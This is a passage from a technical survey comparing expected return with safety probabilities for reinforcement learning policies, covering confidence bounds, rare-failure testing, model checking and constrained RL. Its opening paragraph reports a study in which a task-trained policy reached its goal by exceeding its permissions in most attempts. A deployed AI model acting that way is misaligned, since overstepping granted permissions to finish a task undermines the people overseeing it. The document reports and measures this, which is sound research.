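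A success rate that ignores safety can hide much larger differences between policies. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested three policies on tasks that a policy could finish by exceeding its permissions. All three reached the minimum goal in every attempt. The policy trained only on the task did so safely in 25.0% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the policy before training and 91.7% for one whose training subtracted reward for violations. A goal probability that counted only safe runs as successes would equal these percentages and so show the difference.

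### Reversed rankings and hidden weaknesses

The control experiments differ in what they compare with the return or success rate, and therefore in what they can show about ranking.

| Experiment | Safety measure | Relation to return or success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack, 70,000 and 90,000 episodes | Goal probability from each cell | Reversed near the start, same order on average |
| Racetrack, networks with the highest return | Crash probability from each cell | Hidden weakness |
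| Dead ends in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* | Return and goal probability in selected cells | Similar averages hide a difference |
| Six CartPole trees, König and colleagues | Proof for all start states | Hidden weakness, with real failures found in two trees |
| Fine-tuned CartPole trees, König and colleagues | Number of steps proven safe | Reversed on average |
| Navigation and robot arm, Corsi and colleagues | Share of readings that obey a rule | Safety falls while success stays high |
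| 780 controllers, Amir and colleagues | Existence of a bad input | Hidden weakness |

None of these experiments shows a full reversal like that of policies A and B in the opening example, where the policy with the higher expected return also has the higher crash probability over the same start states. The two Racetrack networks come close, but their order reverses only in one area. The order of the fine-tuned CartPole trees does reverse on average, but their safety is measured by the length of a proof, which may not track the probability of failing. Full reversals are easy to construct on paper, and the published driving rewards would allow them, but these studies don't establish how often full reversals happen in training.

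These experiments also don't show how common hidden weaknesses are. Most of the researchers were introducing a new method of testing or training and had reason to present cases where it helps. Gros and colleagues showed the Ring map because the effect of the start line was most striking there. One counterexample proves that a high return does not guarantee safety, but estimating how often high-return policies are unsafe would require tasks and policies chosen without regard to whether return and safety disagree.

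The benchmarks are also small. The Racetrack networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, Amir and colleagues' controllers have two layers of 16, and the CartPole policies are decision trees with four inputs. König and colleagues still ran out of memory before completing a 200-step proof for any CartPole policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that the most formal methods scale least well across the field. Simulation scales much further, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. For larger systems, researchers therefore often have to estimate probabilities from a chosen set of start states, and they can miss a region where the policy is weak if no run starts there.

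## Estimating the two measures and their error

A simulation estimate of a probability or an expected return means little without a margin of error. For a probability, the margin depends only on the number of runs and how many succeeded. For an expected return, it also depends on the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

### How many runs a probability needs

Each run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so estimating a goal or crash probability is like estimating the bias of a coin. Suppose the formula holds in a share p̂ of n independent runs and its true probability is p. The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that p̂ lies within ε of p with confidence 1 − δ if

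n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating p to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, whatever the value of p. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, but raising the confidence to 99% with the error kept at 0.01 takes only about 26,500.

The confidence level applies to a single estimate. Gros and colleagues' crash maps of Racetrack contain one estimate per cell, so on a map with 500 free cells, an average of up to 25 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. For all 500 estimates to be within 0.01 at once with 95% confidence, δ has to be 0.05/500, which takes about 49,500 runs per cell.

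Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against the Okamoto bound for probabilities because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which excludes a value of p only if, were p to have that value, a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one would have a probability below δ/2. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this interval needs at most 9,701 runs, with the most needed when the success rate is one half. The interval is much narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1. If 97 of 9,701 runs crash, Clopper-Pearson puts the crash probability between 0.8% and 1.2%, while the Okamoto bound puts it between 0 and 2.4%.

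In the opening example, policy A crashed in 50 of 1,000 runs and policy B in 10. The Clopper-Pearson intervals for their crash probabilities are 3.7% to 6.5% and 0.5% to 1.8%. These don't overlap, so 1,000 runs are enough to conclude that B crashes less often.

The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable when crashes are rare. A car with a 1% chance of crashing on each run has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a crash. The estimate p̂ is then 0, so the interval has zero width and excludes the true value.

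Some testers recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. This method is unsound because its intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows. The width depends on the same data as the estimate, so the test tends to stop when chance has made the interval too narrow. This happens even with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

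Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a sound way to stop early if the only question is whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold for crashes is 2%, and either answer is acceptable if the true rate is between 1% and 3%. The test uses a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a crash rate of 3% divided by their probability at 1%. Each crash multiplies this ratio by 3, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The test stops with the result "above" if the ratio reaches 20 and "below" if it falls to 1/20. If the true rate is outside the range from 1% to 3%, the chance of a wrong result is at most 5%. A car that never crashes passes after 147 runs.

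### Rare failures

If a policy has no failures in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/n. König and colleagues used 30 episodes to select CartPole trees. If a policy has no failures in 30 episodes, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the one-sided bound. It takes 2,995 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

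A policy much safer than required can still fail such a test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. After a failure, the tester can't just add runs until the bound looks good enough, because that also means stopping when chance is favourable. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs about 4,740 runs.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how much testing rare failures can require with the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least 100 million miles of random testing to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is at most one per 100 million miles.

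Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous situations more often and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose 1% of start states are icy, the car crashes from those with probability 0.1, and it never crashes from the others. The true crash probability is 0.001. If a tester draws icy starts half the time, each icy run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 runs, the tester will see about 500 icy starts and 50 crashes, so the estimate is 50 · 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001. Ordinary testing would need about 50 times as many runs for the same precision. The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester sometimes draws from every region where crashes can happen. If the tester leaves one out, the estimate is too low, and the tester can't tell this from the results.

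Importance splitting instead starts new runs from states partway to a failure. Suppose a car crashes only by leaving its lane, then reaching the shoulder, then hitting the barrier, and each stage follows the previous one with probability 0.1. The tester simulates 1,000 runs and saves the states of the 100 or so that leave the lane. The next 1,000 runs start from those states, and another 1,000 start from the states in which cars reached the shoulder. Each share of runs that reach the next stage is based on about 100 events, and multiplying the three shares gives an estimated crash probability near 0.001. Ordinary testing would produce about three crashes in 3,000 runs. Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and it helps little if crashes happen without intermediate stages.

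Adversarial search looks for a failure without estimating how likely it is. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the start conditions, using data from earlier stages of the policy's training, when failures were more common. The search then repeatedly drew a batch of random starts and ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. In the median case, it needed 33 episodes to make a simulated humanoid fall over, compared with about 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car, it needed 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with about 1,000. The method works well only if the finished policy fails in similar ways to its earlier versions.

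They also used the predictor for importance sampling, which does give a probability. This sampling changes only how often each start occurs, so it can't make failures more frequent if they result from chance events after an ordinary start.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a different kind of search and tries it on Super Mario Bros. The search first looks for any sequence of actions that completes the task, and records a boundary state wherever it has to backtrack from a dead end that leads to an unsafe state. The tester then puts the trained policy in or near these boundary states and counts its failures. Like Corsi and colleagues' safe rate, these counts don't show how often the policy fails in normal use. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Test Where Decisions Matter* that a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety,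 because such methods have no proper measure of how much they have covered.

### How many runs an expected return needs

If every return lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε in the mean return when

n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

If returns range from −50 to 100, estimating the expected return to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes about 41,500 runs. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 1,000 increases this to 2.2 million, but doesn't change the number of runs needed to estimate the crash probability. If the policy earns a reward at every step, doubling the step limit doubles the range of returns and quadruples the number of runs needed to estimate the expected return.

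Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, use this bound to evaluate neural policies. They note that fewer runs are usually enough in practice, and on one small grid their estimate was close to the exact value of 0.827 after fewer than 100 runs. But with 100 runs the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 0.14, and the estimate could be seen to be closer than that only because the exact value was known.

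The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) makes better use of the same runs. It covers the whole distribution of returns. With confidence 1 − δ, the observed share of runs with a return of at most x is within

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true share, for every x at once. To get a lower bound on the mean, we replace the highest share Δ of the returns with a. To get an upper bound, we replace the lowest share Δ with b. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. Budde and colleagues found that Hoeffding's intervals were 1.72 times as wide on average across 44 benchmark cases.

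For 1,000 runs, Δ is 0.043, and the DKW intervals for the mean return are 86.1 to 98.9 for policy A and 83.1 to 94.3 for policy B. These intervals overlap, so the 1,000 runs were enough to establish which policy crashes less often but not which has the higher return. A normal approximation gives a difference in mean return of 3 ± 2.8 points, an interval that barely excludes zero.

### Unbounded rewards and unsound tools

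Neither inequality gives a two-sided interval if returns have no known limits. However many runs a tester has seen, an outcome too rare to appear among them could be large enough to change the mean. Budde and colleagues show this with a chain whose entire expected reward comes from an outcome of probability 1/1,000. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval, based on the normal distribution, contained the true mean only 39% of the time, because the rare outcome never occurred in the other 61% of cases.

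Discounting solves this problem, because rewards of at most r per step then add up to at most r/(1 − γ). Budde and colleagues prove that, without discounting or a step limit, one can still derive a bound from the number of states and the smallest transition probability. But for a chain of five states, this bound can require following runs for more than 500 million steps.

Their practical method bounds the mean return on only one side. If rewards can't be negative, it replaces the highest share Δ of the returns with 0 and averages the rest, which gives a lower bound that approaches the true mean as the number of runs grows. For a car that loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, the same method gives only an upper bound, which can show that the car is slow but can't guarantee that it is fast.

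Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers. Five of the eight tools that could estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs used a sound method. When the user specified the error instead, only two of ten did. PRISM, a widely used model checker, used Student's t intervals, which are unsound here. UPPAAL SMC used a Clopper-Pearson interval for a fixed number of runs, but recomputed the interval after every run when the user specified an error. For expected rewards, only COSMOS and PLASMA Lab used a sound method, and only when the rewards had an obvious upper limit. The researchers have since added the methods they recommend to their own tool, MODES.

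To see how much this matters in practice, they computed 95% intervals for the expected reward 5,000 times on each of the 44 benchmark cases.

| Method | Cases with less than 95% coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval, 1,000 runs | 31 | 90.8% |
| Student's t, 1,000 runs | 32 | 90.2% |
| Stop when the normal interval is narrow enough | 24 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding, 1,000 runs | 0 | 100% |
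| DKW, 1,000 runs | 0 | 99.9% |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. The normal interval is often adequate, since its coverage averaged 94.6% and many of the shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance. It is least reliable when a rare outcome has a large effect on the mean, as a crash with a heavy penalty does. The sound methods produce intervals wider than 95% confidence requires.

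### Quantiles and tail averages

Because DKW covers the whole distribution, it can also bound measures other than the mean. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it for quantiles and for the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the lowest share t of outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk can also be used as a criterion for choosing policies. One set of runs gives intervals for all of these measures, and the intervals hold jointly at the same confidence level.

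One of their examples is a model with 17 billion states and no upper limit on its reward. With 1,000 runs, they could show only that the mean was at least 11.8. For the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes, they got both a lower bound of 7.3 and an upper bound of 9.2. The upper bound is possible because this average leaves out the highest rewards, which are the ones without a limit.

Quantiles are harder to bound when outcomes take only a few values. If half of all runs return 1 and half return 2, the median is 1 by the usual definition. But a slightly higher probability of returning 2 would make the median 2, so no number of runs can rule out a median of 2. Undiscounted Racetrack returns have the same problem because they take only three values.

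Estimating the average of a small tail also takes many runs. For policy B, the worst 5% of returns average −10 in the sample. With 1,000 runs, the DKW interval for this average is −50 to 0, which is almost useless. The interval is this wide because Δ is nearly as large as the tail's 5% probability.

### What exact model checking adds

Exact model checking has no sampling error, so computing a crash probability of one in a billion takes no more work than computing a probability of one half. It also gives the value for every start state in the model. The results still depend on when the tool stops iterating. Budde and colleagues mention earlier findings that a common rule, stopping once the values barely change, can give arbitrarily wrong answers. Sound methods compute lower and upper bounds on the value and stop when the two are close.

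The main limit is the number of states, which Chakraborty and colleagues put at around 10⁸ for current tools. Their Pac-Man game has about 10¹⁶. For questions about Pac-Man's survival, they could ignore which food is left, which reduces the game to about 10⁷ states. The smaller model is enough to find the highest possible probability of staying safe, but not to check a trained policy whose moves depend on the remaining food, because the model's states don't include that information.

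Another way to save work is to build only the states that the policy can reach. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) does this for stochastic policies. At each reachable state, the method computes the network's action probabilities and includes every action with a probability above zero. As in deep statistical model checking, the size of the network hardly matters, but the method requires a finite model and a policy without memory.

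A shortcut is to follow only the policy's most likely action in each state. In Crazy Climber, a game about dodging falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, but the policy as it ran had a collision probability of 1. The property had no step limit, so a small recurring risk is enough to cause this difference. If a policy picks a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step, it crashes within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63, even if its most likely action is always safe. In Gross and Spieker's two other games, Freeway and Avoidance, both methods gave the same probabilities of success or collision. On Crazy Climber, the shortcut took 146 seconds and the full check took 1,313. The shortcut is the right method only if the deployed policy will always take its most likely action.

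Pranger and colleagues estimate a policy's safety without looking up its choice in every state. Their method computes two safety probabilities for each state, one assuming the best action wherever the policy's choice is still unknown and the other assuming the worst. It then looks up the policy's choice in the states where the decision matters most, and repeats both steps until the two probabilities are close. On a slippery grid with 196 states, 33 lookups were enough to classify every state as safe or unsafe. For a skiing game with 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the results were no longer guaranteed, since an untested state could be unsafe.

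When positions and speeds are continuous, there are infinitely many states, so a tool has to group them. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) divides the state space into regions and computes the lowest and highest probability with which the network chooses each action in a region. Assuming the worst case within these ranges gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Within a three-hour limit, the analysis could typically cover only 6 to 20 steps, for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

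The bound can be far above the true value. In a cruise control task over seven steps, it ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the tool split them. For a bouncing ball that must not come to rest, the bound was 0.63 in one setting with rectangular regions but 0 with octagons. So although a low bound guarantees a low failure probability, a high bound may only mean that the regions were too coarse.

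### Step limits and undecided runs

A simulated run has to end at some point, so simulations often measure the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of crashing within a step limit. Raising the limit can only increase these probabilities, as undecided runs turn into successes or crashes. Policy B left 9% of its runs undecided, so without a limit its observed crash rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 10%, and its goal rate from 90% to 99%. B crashes less often than A within the limit, but it might crash more often without one.

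The return also depends on the limit. Each undecided run counts as 0 in B's mean return of 89.5. The mean would be 85 if all of them eventually crashed and 98.5 if all of them reached the goal. Discounting reduces this effect, because at γ = 0.99 a goal reached after step 100 adds less than 37 points.

Excluding undecided runs makes a policy look better than it is. B's estimated goal probability would then be 98.9% instead of 90%, although B gets stuck in 9% of its runs.

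Budde and colleagues chose the step limit for their benchmarks by raising it until the first three digits of the result matched a reference value. Chakraborty and colleagues compared results under a limit of 1,000 steps with exact results on randomly generated grids. The best policy won 93% of the time in both cases, so the limit made no visible difference for that policy. A slower policy on the same grids might need a higher limit.

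### Errors that more simulation does not reduce

More runs reduce the sampling error but not other errors, such as the one from the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. Suppose five seeds give policies with crash probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 14%. A million runs of the first policy would give a very precise estimate of its crash probability, but would not show that the same method can produce a policy that crashes in 14% of runs.

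With 1,000 runs for each of the five policies, sampling error contributes only about 1% of the variance in the estimated average crash probability. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between seeds, so a much better estimate requires training more policies. These differences matter when comparing training methods, but someone who plans to deploy one particular network only needs to know how often that network crashes.

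Sampling error also affects the choice of the best policy from many trained ones. If 20 policies all have a crash probability of 2% and each gets 100 test runs, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them never crashes in its test. That policy is no safer than the others, and a new set of 100 runs would probably include a crash.

The other error comes from differences between the model and the real environment. In an invented example, a car crashes only if its brakes fail on two steps in a row. If the chance of failure in the model is 0.1 per step, exact model checking gives a crash probability of 0.01. If the real chance is 0.2, the true crash probability is 0.04, and calculating the model's probability more precisely does not reduce the error. Pranger and colleagues' guarantees likewise hold only for the model they use.

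Model error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another car crashes in 1.5% of runs whatever the state of its brakes. In the model, this car is more dangerous than the first, but on the real road it is safer. Repeating the analysis for a range of brake failure rates would show that the ranking reverses at a rate of about 0.12. Measuring how often the real brakes fail would then show which car is safer, and would take far fewer drives than measuring crash rates directly.

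## The case for each measure, and rules that use both

Expected return has the stronger theoretical support if the reward reflects what each outcome is worth. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions ranks those gambles by their mean utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. A trained policy is a gamble over runs, so if the return of each run equals its utility to someone, expected return ranks policies exactly as that person would.

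The continuity condition is especially relevant to crashes. If success is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than crashing, some success rate must make an attempt exactly as good as staying parked. A designer can use this rate, the indifference point, to set the crash penalty. For example, a designer who would start the car only if at least 999 in 1,000 attempts succeeded needs a penalty of 99,900 for a goal reward of 100.

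The theorem therefore supports expected return only if someone chose the reward in this way, rather than picking its numbers because they made training work.

### What a single probability leaves out

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, describe someone who has a ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the passenger may miss the connection. With made-up numbers, suppose the jet costs 20,000 and always arrives in time, the airline costs 200 with a 30% chance of a missed connection, and the ticket is worth 300. The expected loss is 200 + 0.3 · 300 = 290 with the airline and 20,000 with the jet. The jet is still better by goal probability, 1 to 0.7, because that measure leaves out the cost of the trip.

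A probability without a step limit also does not measure how long success takes or how often the policy nearly fails. A car that passes every wall with 5 cm to spare can have the same crash probability as one that keeps a metre away. But if the real steering is slightly less accurate than the simulated steering, the first car will start hitting walls. A reward can include a penalty for driving close to walls, and a model checker can test a separate property such as "never within 20 cm of a wall".

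### Probabilities as a common standard

A goal probability of 0.9 means the same thing whatever reward was used to train the policy, but a mean return depends on the reward values. Racetrack studies, for example, have used crash penalties of both 50 and 20. With a goal reward of 100, a car that reaches the goal in 90% of runs and crashes in the rest has a mean undiscounted return of 85 under the larger penalty and 88 under the smaller. Readers also can't recover the probabilities from the return, because policies with very different crash rates can have the same return.

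Crash probabilities of 0.02 from two papers are comparable only if both papers count the same events as crashes, use the same start distribution, and allow the same number of steps. But a paper can state these conditions in a sentence, while people often choose the numbers in a reward function by trial and error.

A probability is also easy to compare with a required limit, such as at most one crash in 1,000 runs. An expected return can sometimes guarantee that a policy meets such a limit too. With +100 for the goal, −50 for a crash and no discounting, an expected return of R means that the crash probability is at most (100 − R)/150, so a return of at least 99.85 guarantees that the policy meets the limit. A lower return does not guarantee this, because the missing points may come from crashes or from undecided runs.

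A limit on crash probability implies a penalty for each crash. Suppose an operator can choose at random before each run between policy A (95% successes, 5% crashes) and policy B (90% and 1%). Raising the crash limit from 3% to 4% raises the highest goal probability from 0.925 to 0.9375. That is 1.25 extra successes for each extra crash, so these limits imply a crash penalty of 125, the value at which A and B have equal returns. Someone who sets a limit of 3% without knowing which policies are available can't know the implied penalty in advance.

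### Crashes of unequal severity

Two more invented policies both reach the goal in 98% of runs and crash in 2%. When they crash, the gentle one scrapes a wall at 5 km/h and the violent one hits it at 50 km/h. Their crash probabilities are equal. Their undiscounted returns under the usual reward are also equal, at 97, because the penalty is 50 however severe the crash is.

Either measure can be made to distinguish the gentle policy from the violent one. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a designer might subtract 10 points for the scrape and 1,000 for the hard impact. The expected return is then 97.8 for the gentle policy and 78 for the violent one. A model checker can instead compute the probability of "eventually a crash above 30 km/h", which is 0 for the gentle policy and 0.02 for the violent one. The reward needs a penalty for every speed, while the formula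 needs only a threshold but treats impacts at 31 and 100 km/h the same.

Several thresholds give more information. Suppose a policy has a minor crash in 1% of runs, a moderate one in 0.7% and a severe one in 0.3%, and these count as 1, 2 and 3 points of damage. Its mean damage is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each grade:

P(damage ≥ 1) + P(damage ≥ 2) + P(damage ≥ 3) = 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.033.

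Someone who thinks a moderate crash is as bad as 10 minor ones, and a severe crash as bad as 1,000 minor ones, can use the same three probabilities to get 0.01 · 1 + 0.007 · 10 + 0.003 · 1,000 = 3.08. They could not calculate this from 0.033 alone.

### Caps on expected cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a reward and a separate cost that measures danger. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of stating the safety condition. Its table of representative work lists 22 studies that cap expected cost and only four that cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

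Expected cost is popular because it has the same mathematical form as expected return. If the learner subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at each step, with the same discounting for both, the expected total is the expected return minus λ times the expected cost. Methods based on this idea typically raise λ while the policy is over budget and lower it when under budget, so the designer sets the budget rather than λ.

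Most of these methods aim to meet the budget only once training has finished. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also require every policy used during training to meet it. Their method learns several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it stays within a tightened budget in all of them. Even here, "safe" means that the expected cost is below a threshold.

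A cap on expected cost can treat very different policies alike. One car touches a cone in every episode, at a cost of 1. Another drives perfectly in 99% of episodes and spends 100 steps off the road in the rest, at a cost of 1 per step. Both have an expected cost of 1, but their violation probabilities are 1 and 0.01. The two measures are related by

expected cost = violation probability × mean cost of an episode with a violation.

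If every unsafe step adds 1 to an episode's cost, an episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so the violation probability is at most the expected cost. This is a case of Markov's inequality. Wachi and colleagues derive the same bound by adding up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, a sum that is never less than the probability of being unsafe at least once.

A budget of 0.01 therefore limits the violation probability to at most 1%, but a budget of 1 or more places no limit on it, because no probability exceeds 1. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, the usual budget is 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A robot can meet that budget and still enter a hazard in every episode, as long as it averages no more than 25 steps there per episode.

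A small budget can also be stricter than intended. If each trip off the road lasts 100 steps, a budget of 0.01 allows only one such trip in 10,000 episodes. Discounting the costs can instead make a budget too lenient. With a discount factor of 0.99, being unsafe at step 200 counts as only 0.135, so a policy that always fails there would meet a budget of 0.14.

The simplest solution is to assign a cost of 1 to the first violation only, without discounting, so that the expected cost equals the violation probability. If a task continues after a violation, the state needs a flag that records whether one has already occurred. Training is still not easy. Wachi and colleagues call direct optimisation under a probability limit "quite challenging" and note that most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

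Some formulations require the safety condition to hold with probability 1. According to the survey, this usually gives safer policies with lower rewards. On a slippery track where even the best driver sometimes hits a wall, no policy that attempts the track could avoid crashes with probability 1.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that expected cost spreads a momentary danger over the whole trajectory, although a collision can happen in a single step. They train one controller for the task and another for emergencies. They train the emergency controller to maximise the long-run chance of staying in safe states, even if the task controller chooses the most dangerous actions.

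They tested this on a small grid and a simplified version of a Safety Gymnasium driving task. For each trained policy, they calculated the probabilities of reaching the goal and of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions. Their own policies had exactly zero probability of entering an unsafe state. Two earlier methods had a high probability of doing so and were less likely to reach the goal.

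However, both environments include a "Shield" mode that blocks moves into unsafe states, so a policy can avoid all violations by always using it. The earlier methods also had this mode but evidently didn't always use it. The test is good evidence that the new method finds a safe option when one exists, but it provides little evidence about tasks where every route carries some risk.

### How six rules rank policies A and B

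Several rules use both kinds of measure, or a compromise between them. The table shows six of these rules applied to policies A and B. Returns are undiscounted, with +100 for the goal and −50 for a crash.

| Rule | Choices to make in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest return within a crash limit | Reward and limit | B at a limit of 3%, A at 6%, neither at 0.5% |
| Highest goal probability, then lowest cost | Cost and margin for ties | A |
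| Lowest crash probability, then highest return | Reward and margin for ties | B |
| GUBS utility | Value of the goal and utility of each cost | A if the goal is valuable enough, otherwise it depends on speed |
| Pareto front | List of measures | Keeps both |
| Average of the worst returns | Reward and share of runs | B for shares between 1% and 7%, A above 7% |

### Return within a crash limit

Once a policy reaches a crash limit, it cannot accept more crashes in exchange for more successes, even if that would raise its reward. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a limit during training in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield filters the policy's actions. It normally allows an action only if some way of continuing has at least a 0.95 probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. They measured the final policies'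 mean reward by simulation and computed the probability of unsafe behavior with the model checker PRISM.

| Environment | Steps the shield looks ahead | Mean reward | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Gravity | 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Gravity | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, and follows it for 100 steps. In Gravity, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must avoid falling in. Each row averages 100 training runs from the same start state. In both environments, higher reward goes with a higher unsafe probability, so ranking by safety fully reverses the ranking by reward, unlike in the earlier experiments. The rewards appear to exclude the training penalty for violations, as the paper's plots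 do, so they measure success at the task rather than the full training return. Brorholt and colleagues built both environments as benchmarks for conflicts between reward and safety, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are elsewhere.

The results also show that limiting the risk of each decision is different from limiting the risk over a whole run. The shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, and when no action is safe enough, it allows those close to the safest. In an aircraft task, the final policies were unsafe in about 8% of runs despite the 5% threshold. A limit used to choose between finished policies should therefore apply to the risk over the whole run.

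Any fixed limit creates a sharp cutoff. A 3% limit disqualifies a policy with a 3.1% crash probability however often it succeeds. The rule can also break independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which says that mixing two options with the same third outcome should not change which is better. Under the 3% limit, the rule chooses B because A crashes in 5% of trips. If half of all trips are cancelled at random, A crashes in only 2.5% of scheduled trips, so the rule chooses A for its higher return. The choice changes even though the cancelled trips are the same for both policies. That change makes sense if the operator cares about the total number of crashes in a fleet, but not if the limit is meant to protect the passenger on each trip that takes place.

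### Goal probability first, then cost

Kolobov and colleagues contrast the concert with an ascent of Mount Everest. They argue that climbers can assign an infinite cost to death. If every route carries some risk of death, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank the plans. They propose choosing the plans with the highest probability of reaching the summit, and among those the one with the lowest expected cost over successful climbs.

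The first step is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 at the goal, which *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) expresses as a cost of −1. Solving this step also identifies the dead ends, the states from which no policy can reach the goal.

A large finite penalty for dead ends can give the same result as the two-step rule. In one of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5, while a reliable action costs 3 and always reaches it. With a dead-end penalty of 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, although the reliable one succeeds twice as often. Any higher penalty favours the reliable action. The researchers prove that every such problem has a threshold above which the finite penalty and the two-step rule have the same optimal policies. They know of no principled way to find this threshold in advance, but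 a penalty of 500 was enough in all their tests on two sets of planning problems. They also solved the version with the penalty at least ten times as fast.

The finite penalty can make a state that still offers a chance of success count as worse than a dead end. If the penalty is 4, for example, a state whose only action has a cost of 0.5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.1. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up at any point and take the penalty.

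Under goal probability, a climber who turns back in bad weather scores the same as one who falls to their death, because neither reaches the summit. Maximising the chance of reaching the summit minimises the chance of death only if every climb ends at the summit or in death. In the car example, B's main advantage does not affect its score, because its 90 undecided runs count as failures, just as crashes do.

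Comparing policies on crash probability before anything else solves this problem, but it can favour a policy that keeps the car parked, because a parked car never crashes. A common variant sets strict safety requirements and then optimises another measure. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool UPPAAL Stratego does this. The tool first finds every choice that meets the requirements, then uses reinforcement learning to pick the best of them on a softer measure such as cost.

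Strict priority also works poorly with estimates. Two estimated goal probabilities are rarely equal, so the second criterion almost never matters unless the rule treats differences within some margin as ties. But a margin can make the rule's preferences form a cycle. Take three policies with goal probabilities of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 and costs of 10, 20 and 30. With a margin of 0.015, the policy at 0.90 beats the one at 0.91 on cost, and the one at 0.91 beats the one at 0.92 on cost. But the policy at 0.92 beats the one at 0.90 on goal probability, so none is best.

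### A utility for goals and costs

The GUBS criterion, which Freire and Delgado proposed in 2017, avoids strict priority by giving each run a utility of

u(cost) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(cost) otherwise.

The function u falls as the cost rises, and K is the value of reaching the goal. The rule maximises the expected value of this utility, so it is an expected-utility rule in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

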